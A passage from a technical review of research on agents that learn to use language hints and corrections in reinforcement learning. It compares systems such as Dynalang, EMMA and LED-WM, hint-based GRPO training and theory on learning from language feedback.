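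This adjustment doesn't depend on the agent's task. It also happens when an agent looking for fruit sees the bottle in passing. R2D2 gets no reward in that situation for having remembered the bottle, and if anything, its training favors forgetting it.

The task affects the agent's actions through the model's reward predictions. The model learns to predict a reward of 1 when the agent has been told "get the bottle" and picks the bottle up. It then predicts a reward for an imagined trip to the living room but not for one to the kitchen, so the policy learns to go to the living room. If the task is to get the fruit, the model still predicts that the bottle is in the living room, but it predicts no reward for taking it. A hint with a single meaning can therefore lead to different actions depending on the task, as "I put the bowls away" requires.

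Lin and colleagues give an example from a trained agent that had received "the bottle is in the living room" and "get the bottle". Its world model predicted that, during steps 61 to 65 of the episode, the bottle would appear in the last corner of the living room and the reward would be 0 for four steps and then 1. This is a single example chosen by the people who built the system, but it includes predictions of both what the agent would see and what reward it would receive.

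### Agents that learned to read from reward alone

Others had already trained agents to read with reward as the only signal. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced a game, Read to Fight Monsters, in which the agent gets a goal such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest" and a document of rules. To win, it has to find out which monsters belong to that team, see which of them is present, look up what kind of weapon beats it, pick up that weapon and then attack. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a small penalty per step during training. The rules change every episode, and the training and test games share no combination of monster, team, weapon and element.

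Zhong and colleagues' network, txt2π, lets the text adjust how the agent processes the grid and the grid adjust how it processes the text, and it picks out the parts of the document that bear on the goal and the current scene. On the simplest version, the agent won 84% of training games and 83% of games with unseen rules. They trained it with IMPALA, the same algorithm that could barely learn HomeGrid's tasks, so the network made a large difference. When they removed any one of three components, the win rate dropped to 49%. Those weaker agents often picked up a weapon at random and then attacked the right monster, as one would expect from an agent that has learned to use the goal but not the rules about weapons.

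The full game was much harder. When trained on it directly, txt2π won 23% of the time. Training with a *curriculum*, which moves from easy versions of the game to hard ones, raised this to 65%. The agent won 55% of the time on unseen rules, while people could win consistently. Grounding is also easier in RTFM than it looks, because the agent sees each square of the grid as text. A goblin appears as the word "goblin", the same word the document uses.

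*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removes that help. In its game, Messenger, the characters on the grid are arbitrary symbols, and crowd workers wrote the sentences in the manual, which might call the same character a "plane", a "jet" or an "airliner". Getting the message is worth 0.5 and delivering it is worth 1, while meeting an enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, ends the game with −1. In stage 1 the characters stand still two steps from the agent, and in stage 2 they move. Stage 3 adds enemies that look just like the message carrier or the goal and differ only in how they move, so the agent has to connect "the fleeing mage" with a symbol that is moving away from it.

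Hanjie and colleagues' agent, EMMA, has a mechanism made for this problem. It turns each character's symbol $e$ into a query $q_e$, and each sentence $j$ of the manual into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then replaces the symbol on the grid with

$$x_e = \sum_j \gamma_j v_j, \qquad \gamma = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_e \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If the query for the mage symbol matches the key of the sentence about the mage, the policy sees "enemy" at that spot instead of "mage". It can then learn how to deal with enemies in general, and has no easy way to memorise that mages are dangerous. All the same, the queries and keys start out random, and only reward can bring them into line.

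A neat check shows that it did. In some training games the mage, the orb and the sword always appear together, so the word "mage" occurs equally often with all three symbols and counting can't reveal which is which. A program that matched words to symbols by counting won 97% of stage 1 training games where the groups varied but 51% where they didn't. EMMA won 88% and 87%. It must have learned the fixed groups' names from what happened when it touched them. (It did get help with synonyms, because it reads through BERT, a pretrained language model.)

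These results rule out the strong claim that reward can't teach an agent to use descriptions, but they fit the weaker claim well. In Messenger the goal of the game never changes, so "the mage is an enemy" nearly always calls for the same behaviour, and in stage 1 the reward comes after only a few steps. HomeGrid's hints have neither advantage. R2D2 did learn to use tasks and corrections in HomeGrid, and Lin and colleagues describe both as correlated with reward.

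EMMA also struggled with the later stages of Messenger. It couldn't learn stage 2 without training on stage 1 first, and at stage 3 it won only 22% of its training games. When Hanjie and colleagues gave another version of the agent the correct match between sentences and characters, it won 85% of those games with the same rewards. The rewards were evidently frequent enough for the agent to learn how to play, but not to learn which sentence was about which character.

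### World model or language?

Dynalang did better than EMMA, R2D2 and IMPALA on Messenger's training games, and it was the only one of the four to make any progress at stage 3. But Dynalang differs from R2D2 in at least two relevant ways, because it has a world model and because that model takes language as input. An agent with a world model of images alone might have done just as well in HomeGrid, in which case the results would have little to do with how agents learn words.

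One of Lin and colleagues' ablations tests this fairly directly. They gave the world model only images and fed the words straight to the policy, which had to learn their meaning from reward. Dynalang scored substantially higher than this version. So a world model alone isn't enough, and it matters that the words help with prediction. This evidence is limited because it comes from stage 1 of Messenger, the shortest and easiest setting, and Lin and colleagues published it only as a chart. They don't report the same comparison in HomeGrid, where it would have been most useful.

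The same experiment tested five other ways of getting language into the world model. One fed it whole sentences instead of single tokens, and the other four used T5, a pretrained language model, to combine the text with the image. All five did worse than Dynalang, even though they also use language to predict the future. So prediction isn't sufficient either, and small choices about how words enter the network can decide whether the agent learns to use them.

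The R2D2 variant that also reconstructed its inputs did not improve, which is consistent with the argument but supports it less than it might seem to. The variant had to reproduce only the current image and token, and an agent can reproduce the word "bottle" as it arrives without any idea of where bottles are. A fairer baseline would have had to predict the next observation.

*Language Dynamics Distillation* comes closer to that. It first trains a network to predict what happens next in recordings of an expert, which include text descriptions but not the expert's actions. It then trains the network further with ordinary reinforcement learning, while keeping its internal representations close to those of the original predictor. It never trains the policy on imagined rollouts. Nguyen and Lee credit this method with faster learning and better generalisation on several language tasks, which suggests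 that prediction can help with grounding even without Dynalang's other components.

Another of Lin and colleagues' results counts against this argument. They tested Dynalang on navigation in scans of real homes, with instructions such as "Exit the bedroom, go straight down the hallway". The agent got a reward at every step for moving closer to its destination, so rewards weren't rare, and the language was all instruction, so it wasn't weakly correlated with the right actions. By the argument above, R2D2 should have been at little disadvantage, but Dynalang still followed significantly more of the instructions. This may be because Dynalang had 268 million parameters to R2D2's 10 million, or because agents with a world model learn better in general. Some of Dynalang's lead in HomeGrid probably has the same explanation.

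### Learning from text without a world

An agent that learns language by prediction can train on text alone. To try this, Lin and colleagues trained Dynalang's world model on text, replacing the images and actions with zeros and switching off the losses for images, rewards and episode endings. They then put the model into stage 2 of Messenger with an untrained policy.

An agent that started with arbitrary codes for words struggled at stage 2 unless it had played stage 1. An agent that used T5's word representations did much better. Pretraining the first agent on a small amount of text from the game's manuals closed much of the gap. Pretraining it instead on TinyStories, a set of 2 million children's stories (about 500 million tokens) written by GPT-4, raised its final score above that of the T5 agent.

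The model cannot learn from text alone which symbol is the mage. It can learn how words relate to each other, for instance that "jet" and "airliner" appear in similar contexts, which helps in a game full of synonyms. It also gets practice at keeping track of a sentence in its recurrent state. Lin and colleagues favour an explanation of this second sort, that the model learns how text unfolds before it has to act. The model still wrote poorly. Given the start of a story about an icy hill, one of its continuations was "It was a steep tree, but she was not". A run on the same stories with the words shuffled, like Branavan and colleagues' control with the *Civilization II* manual, would have shown how much of the benefit came from language and how much from the extra training itself.

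*LaLa-World* (2026) takes this kind of pretraining further by using an existing language model as the predictor, whereas Dynalang trains its own small language model as part of a world model. In *LaLa-World*, that model both reads the text and predicts compressed representations of future images. However, the text describes actions rather than giving hints about the world.

### New games

Winning training games is poor evidence that an agent reads the text. The clearest example is txt2π, which won 94% of Messenger's stage 2 training games but 0.3% of the test games, compared with about 2% for a random agent. Hanjie and colleagues designed the test games so that no character carrying the message or serving as the goal had played that same role in training. An agent that has memorised the usual roles will therefore do worse than one that moves at random.

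The table puts the near-zero win rate that Nguyen and Lee measured for Dynalang on new Messenger games next to the results of other agents. The figures for txt2π and EMMA are Hanjie and colleagues' own test results. (Nguyen and Lee list 88, 95 and 22 for EMMA with a curriculum, but these match its scores on training games.)

| Agent | How it learns what the text means | Stage 1 wins (%) | Stage 2 wins (%) | Stage 3 wins (%) |
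| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| txt2π | Reward | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| EMMA | Reward, with sentence matching | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| CRL | Reward, with a guard against memorised roles | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| Dynalang | Prediction | 3 or less | 4 or less | 3 or less |
| LED-WM | Prediction, with sentence matching | 100 | 52 | 35 |

Nguyen and Lee report Dynalang's win rates as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 in a column of percentages. These may be fractions, meaning 3% to 4%, but either way Dynalang did no better than random play.

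The agents that succeed in new games are the ones with some built-in way to connect the right sentence to the right character, or to resist memorised roles, regardless of whether they learn from reward or from prediction. Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang fails because it has no explicit mechanism of this kind.

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests that suspicion more cleanly, because the models it compares differ in little besides how the text enters them. Several world models were trained on 100,000 recorded Messenger games and then tested on how well they predicted games with new manuals. In the hardest set, the three characters had never appeared together, and each had a new role, a new way of moving, or both. When a model with no text predicted a non-zero reward, it was right 15% of the time. The figure was 50% for a standard Transformer that read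 the manual, 70% for one with EMMA's matching mechanism, and 77% for a model that received the correct meaning of every sentence.

Zhang and colleagues describe the standard Transformer's gain over the text-free model as marginal. That is fair for overall prediction loss, which fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, but not for reward prediction, which rose from 15% to 50%. More importantly, the standard model's results varied widely between training runs with the same objective. In some runs it did as well as the model with matching, and in others as badly as the one without text. Apparently, learning to predict the future allows a network to find the general meaning of a sentence but doesn't force it to, because the habits of familiar characters also predict the training games quite well.

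LED-WM, Nguyen and Lee's own agent, combines sentence matching with a world model like Dynalang's and trains its policy in imagined rollouts. It makes two other changes that bear on the argument. It describes each character's movement relative to the agent with a ready-made number, which is 1 for a character moving directly away and −1 for one coming straight towards it. That gives the agent much of what it needs to understand "fleeing" and "chasing", and may explain part of its lead over EMMA at stage 3. It also has no decoder for images or words, because Nguyen and Lee found that reconstructing observations *hurt* performance on new games. LED-WM never has to predict a word. It learns from language by using it to predict everything else, and this seems to be the part of Lin and colleagues' idea that matters most. (Predicting the words themselves may still be worthwhile when they come from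 a teacher's critique, a case that the section on performing well once the hints stop takes up.)

On Zhang and colleagues' hardest set of games, LED-WM scored 1.16 out of a possible 1.5. The best policy trained with their world model scored 0.62, and it needed an expert's demonstrations. But LED-WM's result at stage 2 of the original game shows that it is still far from understanding a manual as a person would. Every training game at that stage has one character that chases, one that flees and one that stands still. LED-WM won 97% of new games with the same mixture, but only 52% of games where the mixture could be anything, such as three chasers. CRL, a model-free agent, won 76% of the latter.

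Nguyen and Lee also had the agent prepare for a new game by reading its manual and practising in a version of the game simulated by its world model. This should have helped a lot if the world model could accurately predict the game from the manual. At stage 3, where scores had plenty of room to improve, the average rose from −0.11 to −0.01, with a spread of 0.12 between runs.

All the agents that coped with new Messenger games had advantages that HomeGrid doesn't offer. They saw each character as a separate symbol in a known position, and they received the whole manual at once, already divided into sentences. In HomeGrid, the agent has to find the bottle among pixels, and the sentence about it arrives one word at a time, often while the bottle is out of sight. To use EMMA's kind of matching there, an agent would need a way to pick out objects first, and a way to remember what it has read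 about objects it hasn't seen yet.

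## Whether hints can take the place of exploration

Hints may shorten an agent's search. For example, an agent that is told which room holds the bottle walks through fewer rooms. A stronger claim is that an agent with good enough information could do without trial and error.

Hints can replace some exploration whenever the agent would otherwise have to search and giving the hint takes less effort than the search it saves. To replace all exploration, a hint has to be true and cover everything the agent would have found out by trying, and the agent has to understand it and be able to carry it out. R2D2 failed to understand hints in HomeGrid, where true hints lowered its score. Even an agent that understands language perfectly may get a false or incomplete hint, or be unable to carry it out.

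### The same hint at two bins

The bins in HomeGrid show how much a hint's value depends on the consequences of a mistake. A hint that identifies which of three actions opens a bin carries the same amount of information for every bin, $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits.

If a wrong action breaks a bin permanently, an agent without a hint gets one guess and is right one time in three, while an agent with a hint it understands is right every time. Suppose the task requires this bin and sixty steps of the episode remain. A wrong guess leaves the agent stuck on the task for all sixty, so guessing loses an average of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 60 = 40$ steps. More exploration can't reduce this loss, because the agent can't test an action without the risk of breaking the bin.

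At the bin that recovers after five steps, the agent can work by elimination. It makes zero, one or two wrong tries, each with probability one third, which comes to one wrong try on average and about five lost steps. (An agent that forgets what it has tried and guesses afresh each time makes two wrong tries on average. Memory alone saves it as many steps as the hint would then add.)

For how a bin opens, the strong claim is true at the first bin, and only the weak claim matters much at the second. In both cases the hint replaces one small part of the search. The agent still has to find the bottle and the bin, and it must have learned how to pick things up.

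### What it costs to learn the language

An agent that starts out with no knowledge of words has to pay for its hints in advance. Let $C$ be the number of extra training steps it needs to learn what the hints mean, and $s$ the number of steps that a hint saves per task, after subtracting any time spent waiting for the sentence. Learning the language pays off after

$$N^{*} = \frac{C}{s}$$

tasks. If $C$ were one million steps, the agent would have to open 200,000 bins of the recovering kind to break even, at five steps each. With the other kind, at forty steps each, 25,000 would do. The true averages are less favourable, since half of the bins start open and fewer than half of the 38 tasks are about putting something in a bin or opening one.

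Waiting for a hint can use up all the steps it would save. An agent that receives one token per step needs at least six steps to receive "Lift to open the recycling bin". If it waited at the bin for the whole sentence, it would do no better than an agent that just tried the actions.

Nobody has measured $C$ for HomeGrid. By the end of training, Dynalang scored higher with every type of hint than without hints, so it had made up for $C$, at least in its current score. For R2D2 with location or dynamics hints, $s$ was negative over the whole experiment, so no number of tasks would have made up for the training.

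A pretrained language model changes the calculation because $C$ belongs to training that is already done, and can be spread over every task the model is used for. This matters most for advice that comes only once. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave each player of a new video game a single message from an earlier player. They left ordinary language-conditioned reinforcement learning out of their comparison because such agents need thousands of episodes of paired text and experience. They argue that such an agent, given one unfamiliar message, would behave exactly like one that received no advice.

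The saving $s$ is also shrinking for some agents as they get better at exploring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A hint about the rules would save such an agent less than it would save a less efficient explorer. The exception is again the bin that breaks for good, where skill at exploring doesn't help.

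### Hints that name the next move

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, tested the weak claim with a language model as the adviser. Their agents learned three tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world: going to an object, going to a particular door, and picking up an object from a described location. Every five steps, the language model received a text map of the grid, the agent's recent actions and the task. It replied with some reasoning and the number of a recommended action. This number and a flag showing whether a hint was available were added to the agent's observation, and the agent could choose a different action.

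On the easiest task, agents with hints reached 50% success after 120,000 frames (steps in the simulator), while agents without hints needed 1.08 million, nine times as many. Both kinds of agent eventually reached 100%, so the hints sped up learning on a task that agents could learn without them. On the door task, the hints made little difference.

| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Always-correct hints |
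| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to the door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up the object | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

In the last column, the adviser is a planner that always knows the best action. Those results show that much of the benefit depends on the adviser's accuracy, especially at the door. When Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of the language model's hints by hand, 73% matched the best action. The sample mixes all the tasks and is small, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

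The planner's hints also test the strong claim, which fails on the hardest task. An agent that was given the right move every fifth step still failed more than half the time after training for 5 million frames. It had to choose the four moves in between by itself, and being told a single correct move evidently doesn't teach an agent how to finish a long sequence.

The hints behind the gain from 17.2% to 29.5% also carried information about the task, because the language model received the sentence describing the mission and neither agent did. When Jain and Grossmann gave the mission text to both agents, the gain shrank to 4.5 points, from 15.9% to 20.4%. They report no error margins for these win rates, and a difference of that size could easily be noise. Oddly, the mission text lowered the score of the agent with hints by nine points. R2D2's trouble with extra language in HomeGrid looks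 similar.

These agents didn't learn to understand language from their hints. The language model processed all the text and gave the agent a number, which the agent could learn to use as easily as a non-verbal signal such as a coloured light.

The experiment does allow another rough break-even calculation, which counts queries for advice instead of training. At one query every five steps, agents made 24,000 queries in the first 120,000 frames of the easiest task, and these saved 960,000 frames, or 40 per query. At the door task, agents with hints reached 50% success after 400,000 frames instead of 475,000, so 80,000 queries saved 75,000 frames. A step in a grid world takes far less computing than a reply from a large language model, and Jain and Grossmann name the expense of the queries as their main limitation. Each saved step would be worth much more on a real robot.

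### Rewards for following a suggestion

Another way to use a language model's advice is to pay the agent for acting on it. Liu and colleagues did this with DLLM, the agent that they tested on the smaller HomeGrid map. A program describes the agent's current view in words, and GPT-4 answers with a few goals, such as which room to enter and what to do there. A sentence encoder turns each goal into a vector. The agent's world model learns to predict the vector for a description of what happens at each step, and when an imagined event comes close enough to a goal, the agent gets a bonus:

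$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^k_t \, i_k \, \mathbb{1}[t = t'_k].$$

Here $w^k_t$ is the similarity between the imagined event and goal $k$, set to zero below a threshold. The time $t'_k$ is the first moment in the rollout when the similarity passes that threshold, so the agent can't collect the same bonus twice in one rollout. The factor $i_k$ measures how new the goal is and falls as the goal keeps coming up, which stops the agent from endlessly repeating something easy. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the real reward.

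This bonus makes a sparse reward denser, because the agent now earns something for going to the right room even if it never finds the bottle. The agent still explores, but in places where the language model predicts there is something useful.

In HomeGrid, Liu and colleagues report a score 41.8% higher than Dynalang's. Some of this gain may come from how they gave Dynalang the goals rather than from the bonus. They included the same goals in Dynalang's input, but as whole-sentence vectors, and Lin and colleagues had found that Dynalang learned worse from whole sentences than from single tokens. Liu and colleagues also added icons to show how each bin opens, which removed the problem that dynamics hints solve.

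Their results in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, are more directly relevant to the strong claim because some come from language models that played without any training in the game.

| Agent | Practice in the game | Advice or knowledge in words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | None | None | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | None | General knowledge | 3.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 1 million steps | None | 14.5 |
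| DLLM with GPT-4 | 1 million steps | Goals from GPT-4 | 26.4 |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | None | The research paper describing the game | 27.3 |
| DLLM with GPT-4 | 5 million steps | Goals from GPT-4 | 38.1 |
| Human experts | Extensive | Not applicable | 50.5 |

GPT-4's general knowledge helped almost not at all without practice, but it nearly doubled the score of an agent that practised. SPRING is the best evidence here that hints can replace exploration. With no practice, it read what amounts to a manual and did about as well as DLLM did after a million steps. SPRING did have one program that turned the game state into text and another that turned its decisions into moves, while DLLM had no such translator for its actions. After four million more steps of practice, DLLM did much better than SPRING.

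DLLM's advantage over other learning agents depends on the measure. Achievement Distillation, a model-free agent that uses no language, had a lower score than DLLM after a million steps (21.8) but earned slightly more reward, 12.6 against 12.4. In *Minecraft*, where the aim is to obtain a diamond, DLLM reached 10.0 after 100 million steps, and DreamerV3 reached 9.1 without any advice. DLLM still trained for 100 million steps, which is the clearest sign that the goals guided exploration and didn't replace it.

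### Groups in which every attempt fails

Language models themselves often learn by reinforcement, for example by writing solutions to mathematics problems that a program then marks as right or wrong. Sparse rewards cause a particularly clean kind of failure here. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and compares them with each other. Solution $i$ gets the reward $R_i$, which is 1 or 0, and the method then calculates its *advantage*

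$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every solution fails, each $R_i$ equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every solution succeeds.

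If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a group with mixed results is $1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 30% | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 99% | 0% | 92% | 8% |

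A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 30% thus makes about twelve times as many groups useful. A hint that practically gives away the answer is as bad as none. (The finding that feedback helps most on tasks of middling difficulty, which the section on what a teacher should say discusses, has a similar shape.)

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called SAGE around this calculation. The model first makes a group of attempts at a problem without help. If they all fail, the model sees a known solution, writes a short plan based on it as a hint, and makes a new group of attempts with the plan added to the problem. If those fail too, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level. The marking never changes, and the model gets no hints during testing.

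Liao and colleagues trained three small models on 15,000 problems and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SAGE | Problems never solved in training, GRPO | Problems never solved in training, SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
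| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The weakest model gained most, as one would expect, because it had the most groups that failed completely. The gains are modest, though, and SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on the Qwen2.5 model. A faster version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and beat GRPO by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

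On the hardest problems, GRPO probably would not have caught up if it had spent the extra time on more attempts. With 2.3 times as many attempts, groups of eight become groups of about eighteen, and at a 1% success rate 83% of those groups would still contain no correct attempt. Liao and colleagues' own test on hard problems supports this. They collected 4,500 problems that the Qwen3 model had never solved in earlier training and let it make 32 attempts at each. Without hints, its benchmark accuracy fell as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting to the few problems it could solve. With hints that the model kept rewriting as it improved, accuracy rose steadily.

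The name "self-hinting" can be misleading, because the hints are compressed from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which had already solved every problem in the training set. The missing idea therefore comes from DeepSeek-R1's search rather than from the model being trained.

Liao and colleagues also trained models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's full solutions, without letting them make any attempts of their own. Accuracy fell from 17.8% to 8.2% for the Llama model and from 65.8% to 41.5% for the Qwen3 model, which they attribute to overfitting. Other recipes for imitation might have done better, but in this experiment imitating full solutions did much worse than giving the model a short plan and letting it make its own attempts.

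### When feedback is provably enough

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out mathematically how much searching different kinds of language can save. In their setting, an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a comment in words. Each action also earns a reward, but the agent never sees it. They measure the agent's performance by its *regret*, which is the reward it missed by not choosing the best action every time:

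$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(R^{*}_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[R_t]\right).$$

The agent considers a set of *hypotheses* about how the world might work. For a HomeGrid bin, these would be "the pedal opens it", "grasping opens it" and "lifting opens it". Xu and colleagues prove that the agent can learn efficiently under three assumptions. First, the true hypothesis is in the set, and the agent knows what reward each hypothesis implies for each action. Second, the agent can check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis. Third, the comments are unbiased, which means that the true hypothesis fits them at least as well, on average, as any other.

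The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how difficult a problem is. It is roughly the length of the longest series of actions an agent could try in which, before each new action, two hypotheses fit all the comments so far but predict clearly different rewards for that action. A comment that eliminates many hypotheses at once makes such a series short.

Their main example is a hidden sequence of $L$ correct steps, with $|S|$ options for each. The last column applies this to the household robot's search for a sequence of seven actions, ignoring constant factors.

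| Comment after each attempt | Difficulty | Robot with 7 steps and 8 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the whole sequence was right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 2,097,152 |
| Which step was the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 56 |
| What the first mistake should have been | $L$ | 7 |
| The complete correct sequence | 1 | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from the first improvement. An agent that knows where it went wrong can solve the problem one step at a time instead of guessing the whole sequence at once. In the last row, the strong claim is true because one comment ends the search.

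Xu and colleagues also prove that language feedback is never harder to learn from than reward, as long as the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps all hypotheses that fit the comments so far. If some action is best under every one of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis allows, which either yields a high reward or eliminates that hypothesis. Over $T$ attempts, its regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension (leaving out a factor for the number of distinct hypotheses). Because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

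These guarantees rest on assumptions that remove much of what made HomeGrid hard. An agent that can check a comment against a hypothesis already understands the language, and R2D2 and Dynalang trained for millions of steps trying to reach that point. The proof also covers only problems in which each attempt starts afresh, so a wrong action wastes one attempt, whereas in HomeGrid it can break a bin for the rest of the episode. Xu and colleagues point out that the transfer eluder dimension can also overstate a problem's difficulty. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though HELiX solves the problem in one step.

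Experiments with HELiX suggest that an agent should still explore on purpose even when its feedback is informative. In the version tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes several hypotheses and scores actions under each of them. This version collected more reward in text versions of *Battleship* and *Minesweeper* than the same model did when it formed one hypothesis and acted on it at once. The difference was especially large in *Minesweeper*, where the player needs to gather information.

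### Knowing the rules and playing well

Colas and colleagues' video games come close to a direct test of whether knowing is enough. The players see a grid of coloured squares and have to find out what each colour does and how to win. In all, 120 people took part, divided equally between playing from experience alone, with advice from an earlier human player, and with advice from a computer model. The same model also played the games itself. It holds 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a small program $T$ that it can run, and updates their probabilities from its experience $E$ and the advice $L$:

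$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\, P(L \mid T)\, P(T).$$

A language model estimates $P(L \mid T)$, the probability that someone who believed the rules in program $T$ would write the advice $L$. The advice "avoid yellow", for example, makes programs in which yellow is deadly more likely. Advice and experience are therefore both evidence about the rules, and either can make up for a lack of the other.

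Human advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. In four of the games, players who received a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Such warnings are the most useful case of the weak claim, because they can teach a rule that a player would otherwise learn by dying. Advice helped people least in games that demand fast reactions and precise movements, such as shooting down missiles, because players still had to practice pressing the keys in time.

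The model plans quickly and accurately over the short term, so it needs less of such practice. When Colas and colleagues gave it the true rules as a program, it won most games in its first life. For an agent that can already plan, complete and correct knowledge of the rules makes exploration nearly unnecessary. But a program is much more precise than a sentence from another player. A plain language model without that planner also did not learn significantly better when it received the same human advice.

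Two tests of language models with far longer texts had similar results. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models play 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, for up to 500 steps each, with and without the official clue booklets. The clues are often cryptic and don't amount to a walkthrough. On average, GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through the games without the booklets and 70.0% with them. DeepSeek R1, a weaker model, went from 15.2% to 23.8%. The strongest players gained most from the clues, presumably because a player still has to work out where a clue applies and what to type.

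Even with the booklets, most models failed to finish the majority of the games. Some failures weren't caused by missing information. In one game, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had recorded on the way up. The models could also return to any earlier point in a game without penalty, so no mistake was permanent. If mistakes had been permanent, the clues might have helped even more. The models date from mid-2025, and stronger ones would surely get further both with and without help.

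Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Epoch AI tested three leading models of mid-2026 on Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game in which an expert reaches about 20 of 21 objectives. When given all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of, the models reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than they did with the rulebook and their own notes from repeated play, and they stayed far below the expert.

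That result supports only limited conclusions, because Epoch AI has since replaced the guide with one that contains more specific, step-by-step instructions, and reports a larger improvement. The two guides differ in how much they leave the player to work out. General advice to avoid damage, for example, is no use until the player can spot which card to play this turn to avoid it, whereas a step-by-step guide supplies part of that answer. As a guide replaces more of the player's own search, it becomes more like a list of commands, and any improvement is weaker evidence that the player could cope with a situation the guide doesn't cover.

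### Advice that narrows the search

A hint saves time by ruling things out, so a false hint can rule out the right answer. About 11% of the human messages in Colas and colleagues' study contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that the green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that received it avoided green blocks for their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times in the same period. Touching a green block could have quickly corrected the mistake, but the warning kept them from trying. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

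True advice can have the same effect. Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten model players, each of which had two lives and then wrote a message for the next. Performance mostly rose along the chain, but in a game with two workable strategies, players sometimes did worse than those before them. A message could describe only one of the strategies, and Colas and colleagues think this steered later players away from the other. An agent that had explored on its own might have found both.

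One remedy is to test a hint before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* does this with a method called TRACE, which infers a possible hidden requirement from each comment and tests it.

In a film-recommendation task, *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports that its method, TRACE, had a 73% success rate within 20 tested answers, against at most 42% for methods that simply prompt a language model with the comments. With 60 tested answers, the figures were 86% and 48%. When the experimenters deliberately corrupted some of the apparent requirements, TRACE also held up better than a method that accumulates all of them, as long as it could reliably detect failed tests. Such tests bring back some of the exploration that the hint was supposed to save. This matters little when a wrong answer only means making one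 more recommendation, but in the case of the bin that stays broken, an agent can't test a doubtful hint without risking the bin.

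## Training agents to learn from corrections

A hint such as "the bowls are in the left-hand cupboard" means the same thing whatever the robot has just done. The meaning of a correction depends on what the robot did. "A little further left" sends a robot that stopped at the sink to one place and a robot that stopped at the stove to another, and "no, the other one" is useless to a robot that doesn't remember which cupboard it has just opened. To use a correction, an agent has to combine the words with a record of its own behaviour and work out which part of that behaviour was wrong. After forty steps, "that's not right" could refer to the last step or to the choice of room at the start. (HomeGrid's one correction, "no, turn around", is easier than most because it always refers to the latest move.)

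The agent also has to decide how long a correction applies. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two leading language models had each written a long explanation and the user replied "be concise". One model shortened its explanation. The other treated the remark as an instruction for later answers, promising to keep its responses concise but leaving the explanation as it was.

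### Following a correction and getting better at using them

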